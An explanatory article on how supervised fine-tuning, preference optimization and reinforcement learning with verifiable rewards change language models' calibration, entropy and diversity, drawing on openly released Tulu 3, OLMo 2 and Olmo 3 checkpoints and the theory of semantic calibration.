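# Measuring how post-training changes a language model's predictive behaviour, using openly released checkpoints

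## Predictors, post-training stages and the released checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict trillions of tokens of web pages, code and academic papers, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further, on far less data, until it follows instructions and answers questions as an assistant should. The chatbots most people know are post-trained models.

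Post-training also changes the model's probabilities. The distribution over possible continuations tends to get narrower, and answers the model gives a 70% probability may no longer be right about 70% of the time. For a long time, outsiders could at best compare the model before post-training with the final version, because companies didn't release the versions in between. A few developers, chiefly the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, now publish a checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the model's weights, after each stage of post-training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the same questions on every checkpoint and see at which stage the probabilities changed.

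### Language models as predictors

Treating a language model as a predictor means taking its probabilities at face value, as a forecast of how a text will continue. *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022), argued for a view of this kind when writing on AI safety mostly pictured an advanced AI as an agent with a goal. GPT-3 did not look like such an agent. Its training minimized a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. If "rain" follows a certain context 30% of the time, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving "rain" a probability of exactly 30%.

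To generate text, one samples a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the context and repeats. janus calls a model run this way a simulator, and calls the characters and events in its text simulacra. A character in a story may have a goal, but the network generating the story does not pursue that goal, and will generate the character's enemy just as well with a different prompt.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, turned the view into a proposal for using such models safely. They compare the training data to footage from a camera. Data collectors gather some of the text the world produces, and the model learns to predict what the collection will contain. A prompt then works like an observation. The model infers which states of the world would most likely have led to those words and predicts what comes next. A prompt about the future can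 also change what the model infers about the past. For example, the news that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow is strong evidence that the treasure was there yesterday. The inference also depends on the information the model has. Given a prompt in which Hubinger leaves the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake. Users can only condition on things that could show up in the data, so they can condition on an article reporting a cure for a disease but not on the cure itself, and the article might be a hoax.

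Suppose a doctor gives a model the first half of a patient's case notes and wants to know how the second half might go. The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that complications given a 20% chance occur about 20% of the time. Their entropy, or spread, has to match how much the notes leave open, and should be higher for an unexplained fever than for a routine fracture. She can't list every possible continuation, so she will sample from the distribution, and if twenty samples all describe the same course, she won't see the others. The forecast also has to change when she edits the notes, because otherwise it isn't conditioned on them.

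How well any real network meets these demands is an empirical question, as Hubinger and colleagues recognise. They say a language model might be, among other things, a loose collection of heuristics or an agent with its own aims. They are especially unsure about models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and training favours the ones they prefer. Under their RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the trained model is still a predictor, but it behaves as if it had been given extra context, perhaps that a helpful assistant is writing. Alternatively, training may have turned it into something other than a predictor. They call the matter "highly uncertain" and suggest tests, such as whether some prompt makes the base model do whatever the RLHF model does, and whether a little more training restores lost predictive abilities.

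Measurements of calibration and entropy provide only indirect evidence about the conditioning hypothesis. A drop in entropy is consistent with it, because one particular author is easier to predict than the whole internet. Overconfidence may also be consistent with it, since a model that puts 95% on option B may be predicting that the assistant in the text will choose B, rather than that B is true. In that case, the 95% would still be unreliable as an estimate of how likely B is to be true.

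The best-known early measurement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI measured the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It then grouped the options by probability and plotted how often those in each group were correct. The points lay close to the diagonal, where probability and frequency agree, for the pretrained model but not for the post-trained one. OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The report also notes that the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. These were different questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that post-training changed the model's confidence without changing its knowledge.

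OpenAI withheld the training method and the data and never published the base model's weights, so outsiders could not reproduce the first plot or find out which part of post-training had made the second worse.

### Calibration, entropy and diversity

People often run these three words together, and a model can do well on one while doing badly on another.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports calibration on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

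Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. Sort *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, which usually means the probability of the chosen answer. Let acc(*B*ₘ) be the share of correct answers in bin *m* and conf(*B*ₘ) the average confidence there. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 5 percentage points on average. The value depends on the choice of bins. Ten bins of equal width are common, but *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) cuts at the deciles so that each bin should hold a tenth of the answers. This helps when many confidences are near the maximum, but no binning can separate answers with the same confidence. In that paper's data, GPT-4o Mini has a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions. ECE figures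 from papers that use different bins are only roughly comparable.

A predictor can also have a low ECE while ignoring context. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, despite ignoring that day's conditions. Sensitivity to context is therefore a separate property from calibration.

Entropy needs no answer key. For a distribution with probabilities *p*ᵢ it is

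$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

measured in bits. It is the average surprise one should expect if the distribution is right. A fair coin has 1 bit, four equally likely options have 2, and a certain outcome has 0. Whether a given value is good depends on the situation. On a four-option quiz, a model that gives 25% to everything and gets a quarter of its guesses right has the highest possible entropy and an ECE of zero. A model that gives 99% to its answers and is right 99 times in 100 has almost no entropy and an ECE of zero too. So a fall in entropy during training is no proof of damage. It may just mean that the model learned something.

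Output diversity concerns whole responses: sample several for one prompt and see how much they differ. One way to write it down is as an expected distance between two independent samples *y* and *y′*,

$$D=\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(y,y')\bigr]$$

where everything hangs on the choice of *d*. It can count shared words, compare meanings, or check whether two stories have the same plot, and these need not agree. A model that phrases one piece of advice in a hundred ways has plenty of variety in its words and none in its meaning.

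Samples can also be diverse when the entropy averaged over tokens, which many papers report, is low. If a model opens a story in one of eight equally likely ways and then writes the next 300 tokens with no uncertainty, the choice of opening has 3 bits of entropy. Averaged over the story, that is about 0.01 bits per token. The model can write eight different stories, but its average entropy is almost the same as that of a model that always writes the same one.

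### What sharpening does to a calibrated model

Sharpening means moving probability onto the options that were already the most likely. A small example shows what follows from it.

A model might assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three possible answers on each of a thousand questions. If it is calibrated, its first choice is correct on 600 questions, its second on 300 and its third on 100. Squaring the three probabilities and dividing each square by the sum of the squares, 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

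| | Before | After squaring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 |
| Entropy | 1.30 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Confidence in the top answer | 60% | 78% |
| Accuracy of the top answer | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy of one random sample | 46% | 53% |
| Chance that two samples differ | 54% | 35% |
| Average prediction loss | 1.30 bits | 1.47 bits |

Confidence rose by 18 points, but accuracy did not change because the top answer stayed the same. An ordinary benchmark, which scores only the top answer, would show no change. Someone who draws one sample per question would see accuracy rise from 46% to 53% and might conclude that the model had learned something. The pretraining loss got worse. Two samples now agree about two-thirds of the time, up from less than half.

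The effect of sharpening depends on the model's initial calibration. If the first choice had been correct on 780 of the thousand questions, the model's 60% confidence would have been too low, and squaring would have reduced ECE from 0.18 to almost zero. Base models tend to be well calibrated on simple questions, so sharpening is more likely to make their calibration worse.

Squaring is simpler than real post-training. It applies the same change to every question, never changes which answer comes first, and can be undone by taking square roots. Post-training can sharpen the distribution more on some questions than on others and can also reorder the answers, in which case accuracy changes too and no single correction restores the old distribution.

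### The three stages

The releases with the most to measure follow the recipe Ai2 set out for its Tülu 3 models, which has three stages and a separate dataset for each. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the recipe in detail. Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the previous one, and a chain of such checkpoints is called a lineage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect prompts and good responses written by people or other models, then train the base model to predict the responses, using the same loss as in pretraining. In that sense the model is still learning to predict text, but from a much narrower source, in which nearly every author is polite, fluent and sure of the answer.

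Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. For Tulu 3, Lambert and colleagues built pairs by comparing completions from their own SFT checkpoint with those of other models. DPO no longer trains the model to match how often something occurs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates DPO from pretraining and SFT because only the latter two use a proper loss.

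In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers and a program rewards only the correct ones. This works where correctness is easy to check, as with a maths problem whose solution is known or an instruction to use no commas. There is reason to expect RLVR to cause sharpening, because a sharpened model can earn more reward without any new information. In the three-answer example above, a model that samples from calibrated probabilities earns a reward 46% of the time, while one that always gives the most probable answer earns it 60% of the time.

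Having a checkpoint for each stage matters because one stage can lower a score that another raises. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 405-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 scored 63.4 after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR. Comparing only the SFT and RLVR checkpoints would show a gain of about four points but not the drop after DPO.

Post-training can also change how sensitive a model is to context. For *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 requests and had native speakers put each into several varieties of English. They then measured how much a model's replies shifted with the variety, on a scale where 0 means no shift and 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do. For British spelling, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after RLVR. The drop from SFT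 to DPO is easier to interpret than the earlier one, because Kou and colleagues kept the chat template (the markup around a user's message) fixed across the preference stage. They also found that a model can keep an ability that it rarely shows by default. After DPO, OLMo 2 used features of African American English at 0.009 of their natural rate when it replied to speakers of that variety by default, and at 0.567 when the request asked for them.

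### What developers have released

Most models that people call open are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the finished weights, which are enough to run the model and read its probabilities. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) counts Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 among them, and points out that such weights are only the last product of a long process. A fully open pipeline also includes the training data, code, recipe and intermediate checkpoints. Few developers release all of these. In November 2024, according to Lambert and colleagues, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking by user votes, had public post-training data. Some open-weight models, such as Qwen 3 32B, were even released without their base model, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), so nobody outside Alibaba can compare Qwen 3 32B before and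 after post-training.

Tulu 3 falls between the two kinds. Ai2 has made public everything it did to the model, but it started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not disclosed. A researcher can therefore identify exactly which examples Ai2 used to train the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint from the base, but not how many similar examples the base had already seen. Researchers can check this in the pretraining data of the OLMo models, which Ai2 trained from scratch.

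| Release | Sizes | Base model | Public post-training stages | Public data and code | Steps within stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Llama 3.1 (open weights only) | SFT, DPO, RLVR; also an 8B reward model | All post-training data and code | Release list gives the end of each stage |
| Tulu 3.1 | 8B | Llama 3.1 | A new RL checkpoint on top of Tulu 3's DPO checkpoint | Post-training data and code | Final checkpoint |
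| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Ai2's own | SFT, DPO, RLVR; an extra RLVR checkpoint at 1B | Everything from pretraining on, with training logs | Thousands of intermediate checkpoints across the release |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 Think | 7B, 32B | Ai2's own | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Everything from pretraining on, with training logs | All intermediate checkpoints of base training |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 Instruct | 7B, 32B | Ai2's own | SFT, DPO, RLVR | As for Think | As for Think |
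| Olmo 3 and 3.1 RL-Zero | 7B | Ai2's own | RLVR directly on the base model | As for Think | As for Think |
| Tulu 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Llama 2 (open weights only) | SFT, DPO | Post-training data and code | End of each stage |
| Zephyr | 7B | Mistral 7B (open weights only) | SFT, DPO | Post-training data and code | End of each stage |
| Instella-MoE | One mixture-of-experts model | Its developers' own | SFT, DPO, RL | Data mixtures, configurations and code for all stages | End of each major stage |
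| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | Its developers' own | SFT, RLVR, DPO; one more alignment stage at 8B | All training data and code | Major intermediate checkpoints |

B stands for billions of parameters. Tulu 3.1 is a small update to Tulu 3 in which Ai2 redid the 8B model's reinforcement learning with a different algorithm. The 8B model therefore has two released versions of that stage, and both start from the same checkpoint.

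Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 (Ai2, 2025). The family has three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models skip both SFT and DPO, and have separate versions for maths, code, instruction following, general chat and a mixture. Version 3.1 added a 32B Instruct model, further RL-Zero runs and a 32B Think model with a longer RLVR stage. Ettinger and colleagues describe the release as covering every stage, checkpoint and data point. The late part of pretraining already includes instructions and worked reasoning, so "base model" is a somewhat loose term here.

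Until recently, Ai2 was almost the only group releasing checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-DETECT*, needed models with known training data to test methods for detecting what a model was trained on. They concluded that only OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 gave complete access to all phases. That already looks out of date. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage of a model trained on AMD hardware, along with the data mixtures and code. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, present a release led by two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, with a separate download for most stages. Apertus is also useful because it ran RLVR before DPO. In every Ai2 lineage that has both, DPO comes before RLVR, so an effect of DPO is hard to tell from an effect of its place in the order.

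Checkpoints from different developers need to be matched carefully, because a model's name and training stage do not always identify the exact weights. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 released checkpoints, with a base, an SFT and a final aligned model from each of seven lineages, including SmolLM2, InternLM2 and DeepSeekMath. The published SmolLM2 SFT model is listed as trained from a version with a longer context window, but the comparison uses the ordinary published base model, so it does not isolate the effect of SFT. For Zephyr, *Coopshift* uses an SFT checkpoint called mistral-7b-sft-beta, while *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses one called zephyr-7b-sft-full, so results for "Zephyr after SFT" in different papers may come from different weights.

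Models in the same family can also differ in more than size. Shi and colleagues had to build separate SFT and DPO test sets for each of the four OLMo 2 models, from 1B to 32B, because the models' training data differ. A trend across those models could therefore come from scale or from the data.

Because the whole pipeline is public, outsiders can also rerun a stage. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeats Ai2's post-training of OLMo 2 1B with new random seeds and on other base models, using the original 866,138 SFT examples and 378,301 preference pairs. The rerun is not an exact copy, because Ai2 made the preference pairs with responses from its own SFT checkpoint, and the rerun models learn from those responses instead of their own.

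## Calibration before and after preference training: Zephyr and Tulu 3

OpenAI's two plots for GPT-4 showed good calibration before post-training and poor calibration after it, with no measurement in between. The SFT checkpoints of Zephyr and Tulu 3 make an intermediate measurement possible. In both lineages, the model is clearly worse calibrated after DPO. The effect of SFT is less clear, partly because nobody has published one of the most useful numbers.

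A theory from November 2025 predicts much of this. It explains why training with cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining and SFT, should lead to calibrated answers, and why DPO and reinforcement learning may not.

### Confidence in a meaning

On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B is the model's confidence in answer B. On an open question, the model splits its probability among many phrasings of the same answer. Asked for the capital of France, it may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one string is a poor guide to its confidence in Paris.

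*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper by researchers at Apple, measures a model's confidence by sampling. The researchers draw 50 answers to each question from the model's unmodified probabilities. Another language model then reduces each answer to its core and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The share of samples in the largest group is the semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, the largest group's answer is correct 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

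In symbols, let *B*ₓ(*z*) be the group to which the string *z* belongs as an answer to question *x*. The probability of group *k* is the total probability of its strings:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

If *k*\* is the most probable group and *y* is the reference answer, calibration requires that for every confidence level *c*

$$\Pr\bigl[B_x(y)=k^{*}\,\bigm|\,\pi_x(k^{*})=c\bigr]=c$$

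One can group answers by any property. The same model might be calibrated when answers are grouped by language but not when they are grouped by meaning.

This standard is weaker than good prediction requires, because it concerns only the top group. A model that gives Paris 70% and Rome 30% meets it if Paris is right 70% of the time, even if Lyon is the right answer in all the other cases. The researchers don't expect their argument to apply to the whole distribution.

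### Why next-token training should produce it

Pretraining scores a model on tokens, not on groups of answers, so it isn't obvious why the groups should come out calibrated. Suppose a model's semantic confidence is 70% on some set of questions, but it is right on only 60% of them. Its loss would fall if, on each of those questions, every string in the top group became slightly less likely and everything else slightly more likely. A model that training has pushed towards the lowest possible loss should not have such an easy improvement left.

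The arithmetic is short. Take all the questions with confidence *c*, and let *a* be the share on which the top group is correct. Multiply the probability of every string in the top group by *e*ᵗ, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average loss changes by

$$\Delta L(t)=\log\bigl(1-c+c\,e^{t}\bigr)-a\,t$$

At *t* = 0 the slope of this curve is *c* − *a*. A small negative *t* therefore lowers the loss if the model is overconfident (*c* > *a*), and a small positive *t* lowers it if the model is underconfident. If *c* equals *a*, the loss is lowest at *t* = 0. For a confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the best multiplier is about 0.64, which reduces the confidence to 60% and lowers the loss by about 0.03 bits per question.

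Theorem 7 of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* generalises this to any model, grouping and distribution of questions. The model is perfectly calibrated in its top group if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its expected cross-entropy loss. The adjustment may depend only on the confidence level. The researchers prove both this theorem and an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when such an adjustment could lower its loss at most slightly.

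The theorem doesn't depend on training, so it holds for a model with random weights as well as for GPT-4. Using it to make a prediction about real base models requires the further assumption that pretraining leaves no improvement that the network could easily learn, which is a conjecture. The closest proved result concerns an idealized procedure that always finds the network with the lowest training loss within a slightly larger family of networks, which actual training isn't guaranteed to do. The assumption is still fairly mild, because a model can satisfy it without being the best possible predictor.

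The adjustment must also be easy to learn, which is less clear than it looks. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely overall, it must already shift its probabilities at the first word. The researchers prove that this takes very little extra computation if the network has access to the probability *g* that the answer will end up in the top group, given the text so far. The network then only has to multiply each candidate token's probability by 1 + (*e*ᵗ − 1)*g* and rescale. The proof shows that a network could represent the adjustment, but it is again conjecture that training would find it.

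A base model should be semantically calibrated when the distribution of its final answers is easy to predict from the question alone, and this condition can be tested. The distribution is plausibly easy to predict for a question about the capital of France, but usually not for a maths problem that takes a page of working, because the working determines the answer.

To check this, the researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. Each add-on had to output the distribution of its model's final answers straight after reading the question. The base models whose distribution was easy to learn were also well calibrated. The add-ons fit poorly when prompts asked for written-out reasoning, and when the smallest model had to answer in full sentences. Training an add-on doesn't require an answer key, so the theory can be used to predict calibration before any answers are marked.

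A wider survey in the same paper covers more than 650 combinations of model, prompt and question set, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and larger ones were no better calibrated than smaller ones. On competition-style maths problems, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.017 when it answered in a word or phrase, 0.031 when it used a sentence, and 0.203 when it reasoned first. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On school maths problems, the most common of their 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. So cross-entropy training alone isn't enough to make even a base model well calibrated, because calibration also depends on the kind of answer.

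### What preference training rewards instead

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning has a different target. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, write the usual objective for RLHF as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

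Here *r* is the reward for a response, π_ref is the model at the start of the stage (normally the SFT checkpoint), and the second term is a penalty for moving away from it. The developer chooses β, which sets the size of the penalty. For each prompt, the distribution that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr)}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. One can confirm this by rewriting the objective as β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same.

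Two answers are enough to show what this does to calibration. Imagine a batch of exam questions that the model has no way of telling apart, on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. The SFT checkpoint gives them 0.6 and 0.4, so it is calibrated. Now reward each correct answer with 1 and each wrong answer with 0. On average A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.4. With β = 0.1, the optimum is

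$$\pi^{*}(A)=\frac{0.6\,e^{6}}{0.6\,e^{6}+0.4\,e^{4}}\approx 0.92$$

With β = 0.05, the probability of answer A is about 0.99, although A is still right 60% of the time. The new probability depends on the difference in reward and on β, which the developer chooses. No positive β makes 0.6 the optimum again, although a very large one comes close.

The reward in this example was fair. If raters instead preferred how B's answers sound, and B's reward were higher by 0.2, the same formula with β = 0.1 would give B a probability of 83%, even though B is right on only 40% of the questions. An ordinary reward for correctness or approval would not correct this, but developers can also design rewards that favour accurate confidence.

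DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. For a preferred response *y*_w and a rejected one *y*_l, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

with σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This looks like cross-entropy, and in a sense it is. But the event it forecasts is which response a rater will prefer, and the forecast is the output of σ, not the probability that the model gives to the text. Suppose that two responses start out equally likely and that raters prefer one of them 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when that response is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as the other. A 60% preference has become a 98% probability. If the data contains only one verdict on the pair, there is no lowest point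 at all, and the loss keeps falling for as long as the ratio grows.

Xiao and colleagues call this tendency preference collapse, and think it explains overconfidence on multiple-choice exams. A model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses may do the same with the letters A to D, whether or not the chosen letter is correct. That seems plausible, but their experiments show only that the overconfidence exists, not what causes it.

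Real training runs stop long before reaching an optimum, and few of their prompts resemble these toy questions, so we can't use the formulas to predict how much calibration a given model will lose. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning, but doesn't rule it out.

### The Zephyr checkpoints

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests the theory directly on Mistral 7B and Zephyr's SFT and DPO models, using questions from two trivia sets and two maths sets, with five solved examples before each question. Mistral 7B and the SFT model were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. Across the wider survey, post-trained models with poor calibration were usually overconfident, as one would expect if training had rewarded them for choosing the best answer.

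The comparison between SFT and DPO is more informative than the one between Mistral 7B and SFT. The SFT and DPO models are one training stage apart, and both received their questions in chat format with the same examples and instructions. Mistral 7B received its questions as plain text, so the prompt also differs between it and the SFT model. Given that difference, it is a little surprising that the SFT model did so well. The five examples may have helped by showing the model what sort of answer comes next, which makes the task more like ordinary text prediction.

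A single lineage can't show whether Zephyr's overconfidence comes from the DPO loss itself or from something about its preference data. Xiao and colleagues tested a different DPO-trained version of Mistral 7B, from a group at Princeton, and found an ECE of 20.1% on multiple-choice questions, so overconfidence after DPO is at least not limited to one run.

### Tulu 3 on medical exam questions

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) give exact figures for each stage of Tulu 3 in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. They tested the 8-billion-parameter checkpoints on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They took the probability of each option's letter as the next token, sorted the answers into ten confidence bins, and averaged the results over five random splits of the questions.

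| Tulu 3 8B checkpoint | ECE | ECE after varying option order | ECE after adjusting temperature | Brier score | Brier score after adjusting temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 14.9% | 7.5% | 4.6% | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 25.1% | 15.6% | 5.4% | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 25.2% | 15.7% | 6.0% | 0.282 | 0.212 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also gets worse when the model's confidence fails to separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

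DPO adds about ten percentage points to the ECE, while the results for each checkpoint vary by only about one point between splits, so the increase is not noise. The change from DPO to RLVR is less than a tenth of a point, well within that variation. This is less harm than one might expect from the two-answer example, in which a reward for correctness destroyed calibration. However, RLVR uses tasks such as maths problems, and a change in calibration on those tasks could easily fail to show up on a medical exam.

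Varying the order of the options is a known way to cancel a model's bias towards particular positions or letters. It halves the SFT checkpoint's error and reduces the DPO checkpoint's error by more than a third. Some of the measured overconfidence therefore seems to come from the question's layout rather than its medical content.

Luo and colleagues give no figure for Tulu 3's base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so we can only guess at the effect of SFT on this exam from other models. They report MedMCQA errors for three other base models: 9.5% for the older Llama 3 8B, 7.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.4% for Gemma-3-12B. If Llama 3.1 8B falls in that range, SFT added about five to ten points, which would make its effect between half as large as DPO's and about equal to it.

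Models built on Llama 3 8B show signs of the same pattern. Luo and colleagues report an ECE on the exam of 9.5% for the base model, 17.0% for a version that another developer trained on machine-generated instructions, and 23.3% for a version that a third developer trained with repeated rounds of DPO. These models aren't successive stages of one training run and their data differ, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that SFT itself harms calibration.

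### Correcting the sharpness with one number

The low errors in the column for adjusted temperature come from a variant of temperature scaling, the standard way to correct an overconfident classifier. A network produces a score *z*ᵢ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number τ beforehand:

$$p_i(\tau)=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

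This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. The squaring in the earlier three-answer example is equivalent to a temperature of one half. Accuracy stays the same, as it did in that example.

Normally one chooses τ by minimizing the loss on questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues' method needs no answers. It runs both models on the same questions and picks the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. It skips questions on which the two models choose different options, because the base model's confidence on those is a poor guide to whether the post-trained model's choice is right, and including them makes the temperature far too high. If the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than 25% on a four-option question,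 the best temperature for that question is infinite.

Fitting one temperature per checkpoint cut the DPO checkpoint's ECE from 25.1% to 5.4%, so most of the error was in sharpness, with the model's confidence too high by a similar factor on most questions. ECE alone is weak evidence for this, because a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day has an ECE of zero if it rains on 30% of days. The Brier scores are stronger evidence. Before the adjustment, the DPO checkpoint scored worse than the SFT checkpoint (0.282 against 0.237), and afterwards the two were level (0.212 and 0.213). A single temperature could not have closed that gap if DPO had corrupted the information about which answers are likely to be right.

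The result is also indirect evidence that the missing base model, Llama 3.1 8B, was not badly calibrated on the medical exam. The method copies its confidence from that model, at least on questions where both models agree, so any bad calibration should have carried over.

The overconfidence can still do harm. Correcting it requires someone to know that a correction is needed and to find the right temperature, and a user who reads a single confident answer cannot do either.

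### OLMo 2 and a wider set of questions

Xiao and colleagues studied OLMo 2 7B after DPO and Tulu 3 8B, and got less clear-cut results. They pooled MedMCQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested on 2,000 questions from the pool. To check transfer, they also tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions that none of the corrections used.

| | OLMo 2 7B, pooled questions | OLMo 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | Tulu 3 8B, pooled questions | Tulu 3 8B, ARC-Challenge |
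| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE as released | 15.6% | 13.3% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 6.7% | 11.6% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ECE after fine-tuning on exam questions | 5.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Accuracy as released | 62.1% | 66.4% | 62.3% | 78.1% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 66.1% | 70.9% | 64.1% | 80.0% |

The paper describes the Tulu 3 model as the DPO checkpoint, but its download link leads to the final release, which was also trained with RLVR. Judging by the MedMCQA figures, this difference has little effect on calibration.

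Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 are both overconfident as released, so the finding extends to a model that Ai2 also pretrained. But a single temperature corrects the overconfidence less well here. It leaves Tulu 3 with an error of 11.3% on the pooled questions, about twice what remained on MedMCQA alone. For OLMo 2, a temperature that works well on the pool barely helps on ARC-Challenge. This is probably because the models are more overconfident on some kinds of question than on others, so any one temperature is a compromise. "Mostly sharpness" fairly describes Tulu 3 on MedMCQA, but the amount of sharpening seems to vary with the subject.

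These numbers don't show what preference training does in general, because Xiao and colleagues picked their four models for being badly calibrated. They mention that Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B did fairly well in their tests. Their tables also leave out ECE figures for the SFT checkpoints of the same models, so readers can't use the tables to separate the effect of DPO on OLMo 2 from that of SFT.

### Why was Tulu 3 already overconfident after SFT?

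The DPO results fit the theory well enough, but the SFT result fits less well. The SFT checkpoint has an ECE of 14.9%, well above that of any of the three base models on the same exam. Because SFT uses cross-entropy, one might expect the checkpoint to be calibrated, as Zephyr's more or less was.

The theory can accommodate this because *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that cross-entropy training gives calibration only on the distribution the model was trained on. No one pretrains a model on trivia questions alone, so the researchers have to assume that the pretraining data is large and varied enough for a base model to behave as if it had been trained on such questions alone. They would expect this assumption to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

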